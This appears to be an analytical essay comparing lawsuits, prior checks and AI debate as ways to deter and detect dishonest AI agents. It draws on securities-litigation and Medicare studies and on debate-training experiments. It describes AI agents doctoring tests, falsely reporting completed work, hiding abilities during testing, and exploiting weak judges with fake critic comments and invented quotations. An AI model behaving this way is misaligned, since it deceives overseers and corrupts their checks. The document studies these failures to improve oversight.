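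Critics think courts still make class actions too easy. In a July brief to the Supreme Court, the Manhattan Institute (2026), a conservative think tank, called the Ninth Circuit's approach to approving them a "litigation tax". The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. It also issued the ruling behind much of the evidence on whether these suits deter fraud.

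### A ruling that made companies harder to sue

On 2 July 1999 the Ninth Circuit decided that investors had to present facts strongly suggesting "deliberate recklessness", a stricter test than other courts used. The decision was a surprise, because the court had been among the easiest for investors to sue in. Most class actions end up in the district where the company has its headquarters, so companies in the West suddenly faced less risk from these suits than similar companies elsewhere.

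Researchers can use this as a natural experiment. They measure how much companies in the West changed after the ruling and subtract the change at companies elsewhere over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a national boom.

Hopkins first looked for revenue that companies had probably recorded too early. This shows up when the money customers owe grows faster than sales can explain. Hopkins concentrated on larger companies in often-sued industries such as software, biotechnology and retailing. At western companies of this kind, the measure of early revenue rose after the ruling by the equivalent of $13.5 million on average, or 3.7% of a quarter's revenue. It did not rise in any comparison group.

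These western companies had been unusually cautious before the ruling, and afterwards they became about as cautious as the rest. The threat of suits might therefore have been making them understate revenue. But their share prices also responded nearly 30% less to unexpectedly high revenue after the ruling. That suggests the extra revenue was less trustworthy, although this result mostly disappeared when Hopkins examined shorter periods.

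Hopkins also counted serious restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts and there are signs of fraud. Their likelihood rose by nearly 3% at the high-risk western companies, relative to the change elsewhere. In the published version, *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?* (2018), Hopkins found that the increase was concentrated among companies whose shares had done worst on news of the ruling and those most likely to face well-founded suits. Investors seem to have recognised which companies the threat of a lawsuit had been deterring from misreporting.

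Restatements reveal only misreporting that somebody has detected, a problem that *The Impact of Litigation Risk* (2026) raises about this whole line of research. If fewer suits meant that fewer people were looking, Hopkins's estimate of the increase in misreporting is too low. The estimate could instead be too high, because the crash in technology shares in 2000 may have exposed more bad accounting in California than elsewhere.

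### Whether the threat of suits makes companies say less

A company that fears lawsuits over false statements might say as little as possible. AI developers could similarly train their agents to avoid definite answers. Joel Houston and three colleagues tested whether lawsuit risk makes companies say less, using earnings forecasts, which are voluntary. The American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019) describes their results.

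Companies told investors less after a 1999 ruling in the Ninth Circuit gave them less to fear from class actions. One study matched 467 companies in the circuit with 467 similar ones elsewhere and compared the four years before the ruling with the four years after. The number of class actions fell 50% more in the Ninth Circuit than in other circuits. Before the ruling, the two groups issued forecasts about equally often. Afterwards, the Ninth Circuit companies were about 6% less likely to issue any forecast in a given year, and by the third year they averaged 2.5 forecasts, compared with 3.5 elsewhere.

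One explanation is that investors can also sue over bad news that a company withheld, so disclosing it early helps protect the company. This would apply to AI only if the law penalised agents for hiding what they did as well as for making false statements, because a rule against false statements alone could still encourage silence.

Zhang, Ni and Jin (2023) found in *Litigating crashes?* that the ruling also increased the risk of sudden collapses in share prices, as one would expect if companies were holding back bad news until they could no longer hide it.

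These results are less independent than they look, because they all depend on one ruling, made when western technology companies were going through an exceptional boom and bust. Houston's group best answers this objection by examining two other legal changes. Western companies became more likely to issue forecasts after a 2007 Supreme Court decision reversed the strict standard, and companies in Nevada became less likely to after a 2001 state law reduced the risk of suits.

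Suits may also deter companies that nobody has sued. In *Securities Litigation Deters Corporate Peers from Similar Misconduct, Study Finds*, Bass (2015) describes an analysis of restatements at 2,249 companies, which found that class actions discouraged similar manipulation at the defendants' peers. Bass wrote for a law firm that brings such suits, but academics did the analysis and published it in an accounting journal.

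The evidence that class actions deter some misreporting is fairly good. But these studies measure changes in companies' behaviour, not the value of the fraud prevented, so they cannot show whether the benefits exceed the legal costs.

### Private lawyers compared with the SEC

*SEC Investigations and Securities Class Actions* (Choi and Pritchard, 2012) compares class actions with SEC investigations, including those that led to no penalty. Critics of class actions often compare them with SEC enforcement actions instead, saying that the SEC chooses better targets and punishes the people responsible, whom it can ban from running public companies. Choi and Pritchard consider this comparison unfair because the SEC decides whether to bring an enforcement action after it has investigated, with the power to demand documents, while private lawyers have to file their suits first.

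They divided companies into those that faced only a class action, only an SEC investigation, or both. The strongest cases were those with both. Among the rest, companies that faced only a class action did at least as badly on several measures:

- Their share prices fell more when the alleged violation became public.
- Large investors sold more of their holdings, a sign that they no longer trusted what the company said.
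- The companies were more likely to pay a settlement, and paid more.
- Their chief executives and finance chiefs were more likely to resign in connection with the case.

Choi and Pritchard conclude in the published version of *SEC Investigations and Securities Class Actions* (2016) that private suits target false disclosures at least as precisely as the SEC does.

The first result partly reflects how lawyers choose cases, since they look for large price falls. Large losses might also make investors and executives leave, whether or not anybody lied. The comparison also covers only investigations that became public. *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (2019) found that the SEC investigates 10% of listed companies in an average year, far more than its enforcement actions would suggest. Choi and Pritchard may therefore have compared class actions with an unrepresentative sample of SEC investigations.

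Correia and Klausner compared class actions with completed SEC enforcement actions and found that executives lost their jobs after both, but more often after SEC actions. So the SEC appears to punish individuals more heavily when it acts against them, while private lawyers cover many more cases. Between 2001 and 2014, investors filed an average of 220 securities class actions a year, and the SEC issued an average of 54 accounting and auditing enforcement releases.

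### How much fraud nobody detects

The comparisons so far leave out frauds that neither lawyers nor officials noticed. Dyck and colleagues estimated how many there are by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large American public companies. Andersen also audited Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were also looking for another fraud like Enron's.

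The inference compares companies that got this extra scrutiny with companies that did not. Suppose both groups had committed fraud equally often, and that the scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients. Then

chance of detection in normal times = (rate of exposed fraud at other companies) / (rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients).

If fraud was found at 2 in every 100 ordinary companies and at 6 in every 100 former Andersen clients, then ordinary scrutiny must have been finding only a third of the fraud.

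Dyck and colleagues applied this to 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Companies could not have anticipated the extra scrutiny when they began it, so deterrence does not affect the comparison. The study's totals and ratios imply these rates:

| Type of misconduct | Exposed per 100 former Andersen clients | Exposed per 100 other companies | Implied chance of detection |
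|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors revealed | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| Accounting restatements | 14.4 | 4.9 | 0.34 |
| All securities fraud alleged in class actions | 4.2 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| Cases in SEC enforcement releases | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0.52 |

Their best estimate is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). It combines the first two rows, because new auditors were most likely to find that kind of misconduct. From this estimate, they calculate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

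The estimate would be too low if Andersen's clients had already been more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues found that Andersen's clients did no worse on any of eight measures of fraud and manipulation for 1998 to 2000. The two groups also had similar rates of exposed misconduct from 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded. If that scrutiny missed some frauds, the true chance of detection is even lower than a third.

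The first row of the table depends on only 21 cases, which is another reason for caution. "Fraud" here also includes misconduct that a court might not call fraud, because few of these allegations reached a verdict and a restatement does not prove that anybody intended to deceive.

For small companies, the implied chance of detecting securities fraud was 0.29. About 0.5% of small companies without a link to Andersen faced a class action over such fraud, compared with 2% of large ones. Dyck and colleagues think this is probably because small companies have too little money to attract lawyers. A small AI developer might escape suits for the same reason, even if its agents lied more often than a large developer's.

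### Finding fraud or following its discovery

Class action lawyers had the same financial incentive to sue before and after Andersen's collapse, but after it, more people with access to the accounts, or with a reason to study them, looked for fraud. A hidden fraud keeps the share price up, so it does not cause the price fall that attracts lawyers.

Many suits follow directly from work others have done. After the Department of Justice indicted the auction house Sotheby's for price fixing, shareholders sued the company for not telling them that its profits depended on an illegal agreement. In an earlier set of class actions collected by Dyck and colleagues, 35% of the violations involved a failure to disclose some other breach of the law.

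But lawyers do not always wait for somebody else to prove the lie. According to Cornerstone Research, only 14% of the fraud cases settled in 2025 involved a restatement, in which a company formally corrects its accounts. A company that announces poor sales reveals the harm without admitting that it misled investors about demand, and a lawyer may be the first to compare the announcement with what managers said earlier. Some of these comparisons will expose a lie, and others will lead to weak claims that settle anyway.

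Class actions therefore seem to add more to the penalty for fraud than to the chance of detecting it. Even that penalty is small compared with investors' losses. Cornerstone Research estimates that the median settlement in 2025 was 6.3% of the losses investors could claim. If a third of frauds come to light and each leads to a settlement of that size, a company planning a fraud can expect to pay about 2% of what investors lose. The formula that divides harm by the chance of detection would set the penalty for a company that is caught at three times investors' losses. Since the threat of suits does appear to change behaviour, executives probably also fear for their jobs and reputations.

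Class action lawyers usually need visible damage before they can act, whereas a qui tam relator (a whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf) can expose a fraud while it still looks like good news to outsiders. When an AI agent misleads a few thousand scattered customers, no public price falls to alert lawyers, so they would need another signal, such as a public register of complaints about AI systems.

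Customers suing an AI developer would also need evidence from inside the company earlier than the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 allows in securities cases. If they have a specific false report from the AI, a court could let them see the log behind it before deciding whether their suit may continue, without opening the rest of the developer's files.

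## Whether to check before an action or sue after it

A customer who sues over wrong bills may get her money back, but only after she has paid them. The company could have prevented the bills by rerunning the original tests before it used the agent's software. To do that reliably, it would have to check every job, including those the agent did honestly. Economists have studied the choice between checking beforehand and suing afterwards for accidents, pollution and fraud. They usually call the first regulation and the second liability, but much of their reasoning also applies when a developer's own monitor does the checking.

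### Four considerations

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) compares checking before an action with suing after it on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer can pay, whether the wrongdoer may escape a suit, and what each method costs to run.

Liability is more attractive when the people who create a risk understand it best. A developer that knows its agent's weaknesses can choose the cheapest way to prevent a lie, while a regulator who writes one rule for every developer may demand precautions that do little. Checking beforehand becomes more attractive when the overseer knows more than the companies using the agents, as it might after testing hundreds of agents for companies that have each used only one.

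The case for checking before an action, rather than suing after it, is stronger when whoever causes the harm could not pay for it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls people and firms "judgment proof" if they cannot pay in full what a court orders. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets uses an agent that has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm. Better supervision would cost $200,000 and cut the chance to 0.1%. That would prevent $900,000 of expected harm but save the start-up only $18,000 in expected damages, because it can never pay more than $2 million. The start-up will skip the better supervision unless somebody can stop it from using the agent until that supervision is in place. Compulsory insurance could also work if the insurer can see how well the start-up supervises the agent and sets the premium accordingly.

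The threat of a suit also deters less when wrongdoers expect to escape one. Someone who falls down a broken staircase knows whom to sue, but a customer may not know that her agent lied, and a thousand customers who each lost $40 may not think it worth finding out.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts examine only cases in which somebody claims harm, while inspectors also have to visit people who have done nothing wrong. Shavell thinks societies broadly follow this logic, leaving ordinary accidents mostly to lawsuits and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

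### Why waiting for harm can cost less

*A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) illustrates the saving with restaurant sprinklers. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the long-term risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. Finding out whether a restaurant has one costs $500.

Inspecting every restaurant therefore costs $500 per restaurant. With a fine of $100,000, inspectors need to visit only 2% of restaurants, at an average cost of $10 per restaurant, because the expected fine is then $2,000, the price of the sprinklers. If a court checks only after a fire, a restaurant without sprinklers expects to pay $4,000 in damages, so it installs them. Only 1% of restaurants then have a fire, and checking costs an average of $5 per restaurant. Random inspections cost more because inspectors have to keep visiting at the same rate even when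 every restaurant obeys, while a court has fewer fires to investigate once restaurants install sprinklers.

A court can examine each case more closely than a monitor can because it examines fewer of them. A monitor that reads a million jobs may have to use a short list of warning signs, whereas an investigator can rerun the agent hundreds of times after one harmful job.

Limited assets can reverse the result. If each restaurant could pay at most $30,000, a restaurant without sprinklers would expect to pay $1,200 in damages, so it would not spend $2,000 on sprinklers. Inspectors could still get sprinklers installed by visiting one restaurant in 15, at a cost of about $33 per restaurant. The example also assumes that victims notice the harm, as they would after a fire, but someone who is lied to may not find out.

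### Ambulance rides to dialysis

*Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest direct comparison of checking beforehand and suing afterwards, as ways to stop abuse of Medicare's ambulance coverage. Medicare pays for an ambulance to and from dialysis only if a patient cannot travel safely any other way. Between 2003 and 2017 it spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million of these rides, many of them for patients who could have taken a car.

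One method was to sue. In a 2021 draft, Eliason and colleagues counted 43 criminal cases and 26 civil suits, which reached different court districts at different times. The other method was prior authorisation, under which Medicare paid for regular rides only after it had documents showing a medical need. This rule began in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina in December 2014 and reached five more states and Washington, DC, in January 2016. For each method, the economists compared the change in spending in places it had reached with the change in places it had not.

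| What reached the district | Change in spending over two years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | −68% | −84% to −36% |
| First criminal case | −17% | −32% to +3% |
| First civil suit | −4% | −22% to +18% |

The intervals, calculated from the draft's standard errors, are wide, so a civil suit may have cut spending by a fifth or not at all. But even the largest cut in the interval for civil suits is well below the smallest in the interval for prior authorisation. In the later version of the study, the estimated effect of criminal cases is slightly larger, with a 19% fall in billing and a 24% fall in rides, according to the David Eccles School of Business, where Eliason works.

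Results from the first three states may overstate how well the rule would work elsewhere. Before the rule began, dialysis patients in those states took about four times as many rides as patients in states without it, so there was more waste to remove.

The economists also checked whether patients had lost rides they needed. Deaths and hospital admissions did not measurably change, even among the most frequent riders. In the draft, dialysis attendance fell very slightly, by about one session per patient every three years, and in the later version there was no significant change. When ambulance companies closed as the rule came in, 85% of their patients got to dialysis without an ambulance the next month. But when a company closed after an indictment, 74% of its patients were riding in another company's ambulance a month later.

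### Why the rule did more than the suits

Courts posed little threat to most ambulance companies. According to *Ambulance Taxis*, a summary by the same economists in Microeconomic Insights, prosecutors pursued only a few dozen of more than a thousand suspected firms. Those that lost often paid less than half of what they owed, because a small company can spend the money and dissolve. Criminal cases probably deterred more than civil ones because an owner cannot avoid prison by closing the company.

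Fraud was also hard to prove afterwards. To show that a patient had not needed an ambulance, investigators might have to film a supposedly bedridden person walking. Under the new rule, officials only had to notice that the paperwork was missing or inadequate. A doctor had to approve each request, and doctors risk a great deal by falsifying medical records. Medicare rejected about two thirds of requests in the first year, and it had no money to recover because it had not yet paid for those rides.

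The rule was also cheap to run. Medicare's chief actuary estimated that running it nationwide would cost $38.1 million in the first year and $28.6 million a year after that. Eliason and colleagues estimate that Medicare would have saved $4.8 billion by starting in 2003, or about $11 for each dollar of running costs. Most of the estimated saving depends on treating all spending above the level of 2003 and 2004 as avoidable, and the comparison with running costs leaves out the ambulance companies' paperwork.

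Most of Shavell's factors favoured checking first, since ambulance companies often couldn't pay and usually escaped suit, and the check cost little. The only factor that might have favoured leaving the decision to the companies was their knowledge of the patients, whom they saw every week. The rule dealt with that by asking doctors.

### Audits that looked back

The rule and the suits differed in scope as well as timing, since the rule covered every regular rider and the suits reached a few firms. Another Medicare programme shows what happens when assigned checkers review many cases after payment. It hired private auditors to review hospital stays and reclaim money for unnecessary ones. At the programme's peak, they reviewed 4% of all admissions. Medicare paid them a share of what they corrected, so they had both an assigned job and a stake in finding mistakes.

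*Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) compared neighbouring hospitals, some of which had much more aggressive auditors than others. A one-percentage-point increase in the share of admissions audited reduced admissions by 2%. Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on monitoring, and about 90% of that came from stays that hospitals no longer billed for. Officials had judged the programme only by the money it reclaimed, so they had missed most of the benefit.

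Shi used a 2013 rule to test whether the audits harmed patients. The rule stopped these auditors from reviewing stays that lasted past two midnights. A patient who arrived just after midnight was less likely to stay that long than one who arrived just before, and so was more likely to have the stay audited. Hospitals admitted fewer of the patients who arrived after midnight, up to 25% fewer among those of middling severity. These patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days.

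Hospitals bore most of the cost. For every $1,000 that Medicare saved, it spent about $34 to $42 on monitoring, while hospitals spent $178 to $218 on administration. Most of the hospitals' spending was a one-time expense at the start, partly for software that checks whether a patient needs admission. An AI company answering to an overseer may also spend far more than the overseer does, though some of the money would go toward better supervision.

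The audits came late, as lawsuits do, but they still changed what hospitals did. Auditors could see the bills, reviewed enough of them for hospitals to expect an audit, and could recover money from hospitals that stayed in business. So the ambulance study is stronger evidence against late checks that reach few wrongdoers, most of whom cannot pay, than against late checks in general.

### How whistleblower suits could still save billions

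Leder-Luis, who also worked on the ambulance study, credited four groups of whistleblower suits with saving Medicare $18.9 billion. This is compatible with the finding that civil suits against ambulance companies had no clear effect.

The two studies covered different frauds and selected suits differently. Nearly all of the $18.9 billion came from hospitals that manipulated their reported costs, and a large hospital company can pay a settlement and expects to be in business for years. Leder-Luis chose groups with settlements above $100 million, whereas the ambulance study included every suit the economists could find over one kind of fraud.

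The two studies also measured savings against different baselines. Leder-Luis estimated what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued. Eliason and colleagues tested whether spending fell more in districts with a suit than in districts without one. If a suit in Philadelphia had also frightened ambulance companies in Texas, spending would have fallen in both places, and the comparison would have missed that shared fall. Eliason and colleagues found no fall in neighbouring districts, which counts against a regional effect but cannot rule out a national one.

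Leder-Luis's estimate may instead overstate the effect of lawsuits, if Medicare's new payment rules caused some of the fall in hospital spending. But when a lawsuit exposes a loophole and officials then write a rule in response, the lawsuit can deserve part of the credit. Medicare may similarly have learned from years of ambulance cases which rides to question, in which case some of the ambulance rule's success depended on the suits.

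### When a cheap check exists

Prior authorisation suited dialysis rides because each patient made the same journey about three times a week, so one decision covered many rides. Doctors could judge the need in advance, and waiting for an answer rarely put anyone in danger. Medicare did not apply the rule to emergency rides, where waiting could be fatal.

Some AI dishonesty is easy to check. A program can compare a coding agent's test file with the original and rerun the tests. If the agent says it sent an email or made a payment, the program can check that against the record. But if an agent reports that it searched the medical literature and found no evidence against a drug, a full check means repeating the search. There may be no agreed way to check a claim that a new design is safe.

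Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents that nobody could repair later. Let *q* be the share of jobs that contain a lie, *d* the share of those lies that the check catches, and *u* the irreparable harm from each lie. Running the check costs *c* per job, following up a flag costs *r*, and the check wrongly flags a share *f* of honest jobs. The check is worth its cost if

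*q* × *d* × *u* > *c* + [*q* × *d* + (1 − *q*) × *f*] × *r*.

Suppose one job in 1,000 contains a lie and each flag costs $10 to follow up. Comparing test files might cost one cent a job, catch every forbidden edit and never flag an honest job. The comparison is worth doing if a lie causes more than $20 of irreparable harm. A probe that reads the agent's activations costs almost nothing to run, but the best-known one caught 73% of lies in a corrected test and flagged 1% of honest answers. At those rates, it would be worth using only if the harm exceeded about $147, because most of the money would be spent following up false alarms.

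If a company can fully refund a wrong bill, *u* may be close to zero for that bill, and waiting for complaints can make sense. But the same doctored test could cause thousands of wrong bills, and some customers would never complain. The company should count all the harm it will probably never repair, including harm that nobody reports.

### What a late finding can still do

Suppose a customer proves in 2028 that a coding agent doctored its tests in 2026. If the company still has money, it can compensate her.

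Even if the developer has retired the 2026 model, the training task that rewarded doctored tests may still be in use, and fixing it would improve later models. But if the developer has since changed how it trains models, it may learn very little from the finding.

Deterrence is harder, because the model that lied owns nothing and a court cannot imprison it. The penalty falls on the developer or the company that used the agent, and it prevents lies only if people there expected it when they decided how to train and supervise the model. Some of those people may have left by the time a court rules, and the company may have closed. Half of whistleblower lawsuits about health care take more than about 2.6 years. A start-up with a 30% chance of failing each year has a 40% chance of lasting that long.

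Developers could try to make later checks affect a model's behavior. During training, they could let a stronger checker spend days on a sample of old answers, then withhold the reward for any lies it found. The model might learn to be honest even when the first check would miss a lie, or it might learn which lies the slower checker misses. Telling a model that someone will audit its work in two years can change its behavior only if training has made it act on such warnings.

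### Harm that spreads or that nobody can undo

Discovering dishonesty late is least useful when the harm is permanent. An agent may falsely report that it has backed up a company's records, and the company may then delete the only copy. A model that hides a dangerous ability during testing may lead its developer to publish its weights, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. In such cases, lawsuits can help only if the threat of one makes a company careful in advance, and that threat is weak if the harm would exceed what the company owns.

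This is the strongest reason for checking some actions beforehand, but it doesn't require checking all of them. The company could let the agent work freely on a copy of its records and stop it only when it is about to delete the originals. Keeping the originals for another year would be even simpler. A false report that all the records had arrived would then be a nuisance the company could fix, even if no monitor detected the lie.

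Other lies start small and spread because people or other agents rely on them. Suppose an agent invents a research result in a report and, each month, every affected report leads to one new report that repeats the error. There would be eight affected reports after three months and 4,096 after a year. Even a perfect late check would leave a lot of work to redo, and some people would already have acted on the reports. Real errors rarely spread so regularly, but a company that lets agents build on each other's work should check results before they enter the shared record.

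### Keeping records for stronger models

People who favour late checks can reply that searching old logs with newer models keeps getting cheaper. If reviewing a million logs costs $100,000 today and the price halves every year, the same review would cost $25,000 in two years, and the newer model would probably also be a better reviewer.

More frequent detection would also reduce the fines needed to deter lying to amounts that smaller companies could pay. If later models raise the share of lies that somebody eventually finds from 10% to 50%, the necessary fine falls from ten times the harm to twice the harm.

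Rechecking old work also shows roughly what share of lies the original monitor caught. Suppose a stronger model reviews 10,000 randomly chosen jobs from last year, and people confirm 30 of the lies it finds. If the original monitor had flagged 12 of them, it caught about 40%. With only 30 cases, the true figure could plausibly be between 25% and 58%, and it could be lower still if the stronger model missed some lies. Even a rough figure would help the developer decide how to penalise the lies that its monitor detects. Measuring the monitor is probably the best use of old records, since it can improve checks on future jobs even when past harm can't be repaired.

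A log may lack necessary evidence, such as what a web page contained on the day an agent visited it. An agent with enough access might alter its own log, so a separate system should record its commands. The developer also has reasons to delete logs, some of them good, such as protecting customers' privacy. An outside custodian could keep encrypted copies and release them only for an agreed review.

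A stronger reviewer will also find many false statements that the older agent could not have recognised as false. Under Evans and colleagues' standard of negligent falsehood, which compares a system with others of its time, companies would not have to pay for honest mistakes that became obvious only later.

### Whether passing a check should prevent a suit

Economists have considered using checks and lawsuits together. In Shavell (1984), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, regulators know too little about the risk, and some wrongdoers escape suit or cannot pay. Under these conditions, either method may be better than the other, but using both is generally better than using one.

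Shavell would let people sue even when a company has followed the rules, because regulators can afford to check only a few aspects of its conduct. If a restaurant passes its fire inspection but blocks an exit the next evening, the inspection should not protect it in court. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, worry more about mistaken verdicts, because unpredictable courts can discourage firms from doing useful things. They therefore argue that meeting a safety standard should sometimes reduce the penalty and sometimes rule out liability.

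A developer's protection should depend on how well its check covers the lie in question. Comparing test files settles whether the agent edited them, so a developer that always makes the comparison and acts on the result could reasonably have a defence if a court later misreads the evidence about an edit. But a developer that passed this check should still have to answer a suit over missing customer records, because the check is irrelevant to whether the agent moved every record to a new database.

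## Whether a weaker judge can use what opponents tell it

An opponent that finds a false answer helps only if the judge recognises that the opponent is right. If a rival model reports that the billing agent rewrote two tests, the developer can compare the files. But if the rival objects that the agent's design will fail under heavy use, and the agent defends it just as fluently, she may have to choose between two models that both understand the subject better than she does.

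### Early experiments with a hidden text

Researchers usually measure what an opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Judges chose the right answer more often after a debate than after a consultancy, and people were better judges than AI models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first to show that training models to debate could make a judge more accurate, also using questions about stories.

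In these experiments, a debater could help the judge just by quoting the right passage. The advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the story too. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic without hiding any text from the judge, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. AI developers are often in this position, since they can open every file their agent wrote but may not be able to evaluate the work.

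### Training a model to face a critic

In most experiments, already trained models argue, and the result isn't used to train them further. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and the trained model soon overtook it. The researchers compared training with and without an opponent, using the correct answers only to measure progress. In a separate run, they trained the model directly on the correct answers to get a rough upper limit on performance.

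In the version without an opponent, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, writing a short critique for the judge to read before voting. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

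Without a critic, the model soon learned judge hacking, or winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. It filled its solutions with fake comments from the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

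With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Source of the training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). The gain is small and comes from a handful of training runs. The accuracy also lasted, which matters more because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks and so cannot stop training then.

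Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker judge, which could not reason before ruling and had to explain itself in fewer than 50 words. The model learned to exploit this judge faster. A critique helped, and letting the solver reply to it helped more. With both the critique and the reply, the solver became almost as accurate as it had with the better judge and one critique. A reply made no difference with the better judge.

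In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, probably because solving the problem was the easiest way to win. This was a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to correct.

### Critics that win with bad objections

A critic that earns a reward whenever the judge rejects a solution has a reason to invent errors as well as find them. In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a word limit makes it harder for an honest critic to explain a subtle error.

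Asking the critic to be honest made little difference. Some critics were prompted to confirm correct solutions, and others to present the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, both kinds rarely conceded, and they mixed real gaps in the solver's reasoning with quibbles about the wording of the problem. When the judge was weaker, they also invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question.

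The solver still became more accurate, so a developer who wants only its answers might tolerate a dishonest critic. But the solver and critic shared one set of weights, so the training that improved the model's mathematics also taught it to bluff. The experiment did not test whether it would bluff in other work.

In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the judge performed worse. The solver again became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solver at first, then attack in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

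Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells's group used easier problems, most of which its model could solve before training. An honest critic generally has less to gain on easy problems. If 95 of 100 solutions are correct, a critic that reports only real errors can win at most five times.

Honest critics may also have trouble convincing a weaker judge of what they know. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the solver fixed and trained critics with the answer key. Critics rewarded for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones learned to do so fairly well, but those rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. The judge's votes may have been too erratic to learn from, or too hard to change.

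### Whether the critic needs training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a way to study these effects with fewer resources in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model acting as judge scored every solution-critique pair. The group imitated training the solver to get high scores from the judge by choosing the highest-scoring solution out of ten, and imitated training the critic by choosing the critique out of ten that led to the lowest score.

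Without a critique, the judge rated the chosen solutions to coding problems higher, but they were correct less often. Adding an ordinary critique fixed this, and choosing the most damaging critique added almost nothing. Letting the solver reply improved accuracy on coding problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs. The main experiment used only 28 problems, so it could easily have missed small effects.

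In preliminary runs by Kenton's group, however, critics that did not learn alongside the solver worked no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible, because choosing the best of ten answers puts much less pressure on a critic than a long training run does. Over a long run, a solver can learn which errors a fixed critic misses, as it can with a fixed monitor. An untrained critic may therefore be enough to check a finished answer but not to keep a model honest throughout training.

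### What the critic must know and the judge must check

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critique improves a verdict. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic was not trained to win, so its agreement could be as informative as its objections.

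The researchers used a score that penalises judges for accepting everything. For correct solutions, let *TP* be the number the judge accepts, *FP* the number of incorrect solutions it accepts, and *FN* the number of correct ones it rejects. The judge's F1 score is then

2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

The researchers calculated the same score for incorrect solutions and averaged the two to get the macro-F1. If 70 solutions in 100 are correct and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

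The table shows how much macro-F1 changed between consultancy and debate, and how often judges that reached the right verdict had done their own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Own checking in consultancy | Own checking in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
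| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the judge's prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4, not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairs, the critics were no better than the judge, and the judges did less checking once a critic had spoken, often just summarising its opinion. The experiment cannot show which condition matters more, because there were only five pairs and both conditions failed in the same two.

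Where debate helped, the share of incorrect solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. This is especially useful if the verdict is used as a training reward, because training would then reinforce fewer wrong answers.

The critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals changed few verdicts. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same gain on the programming problems. The developer in the billing example could therefore get most of the benefit by asking for one independent critique of the agent's code.

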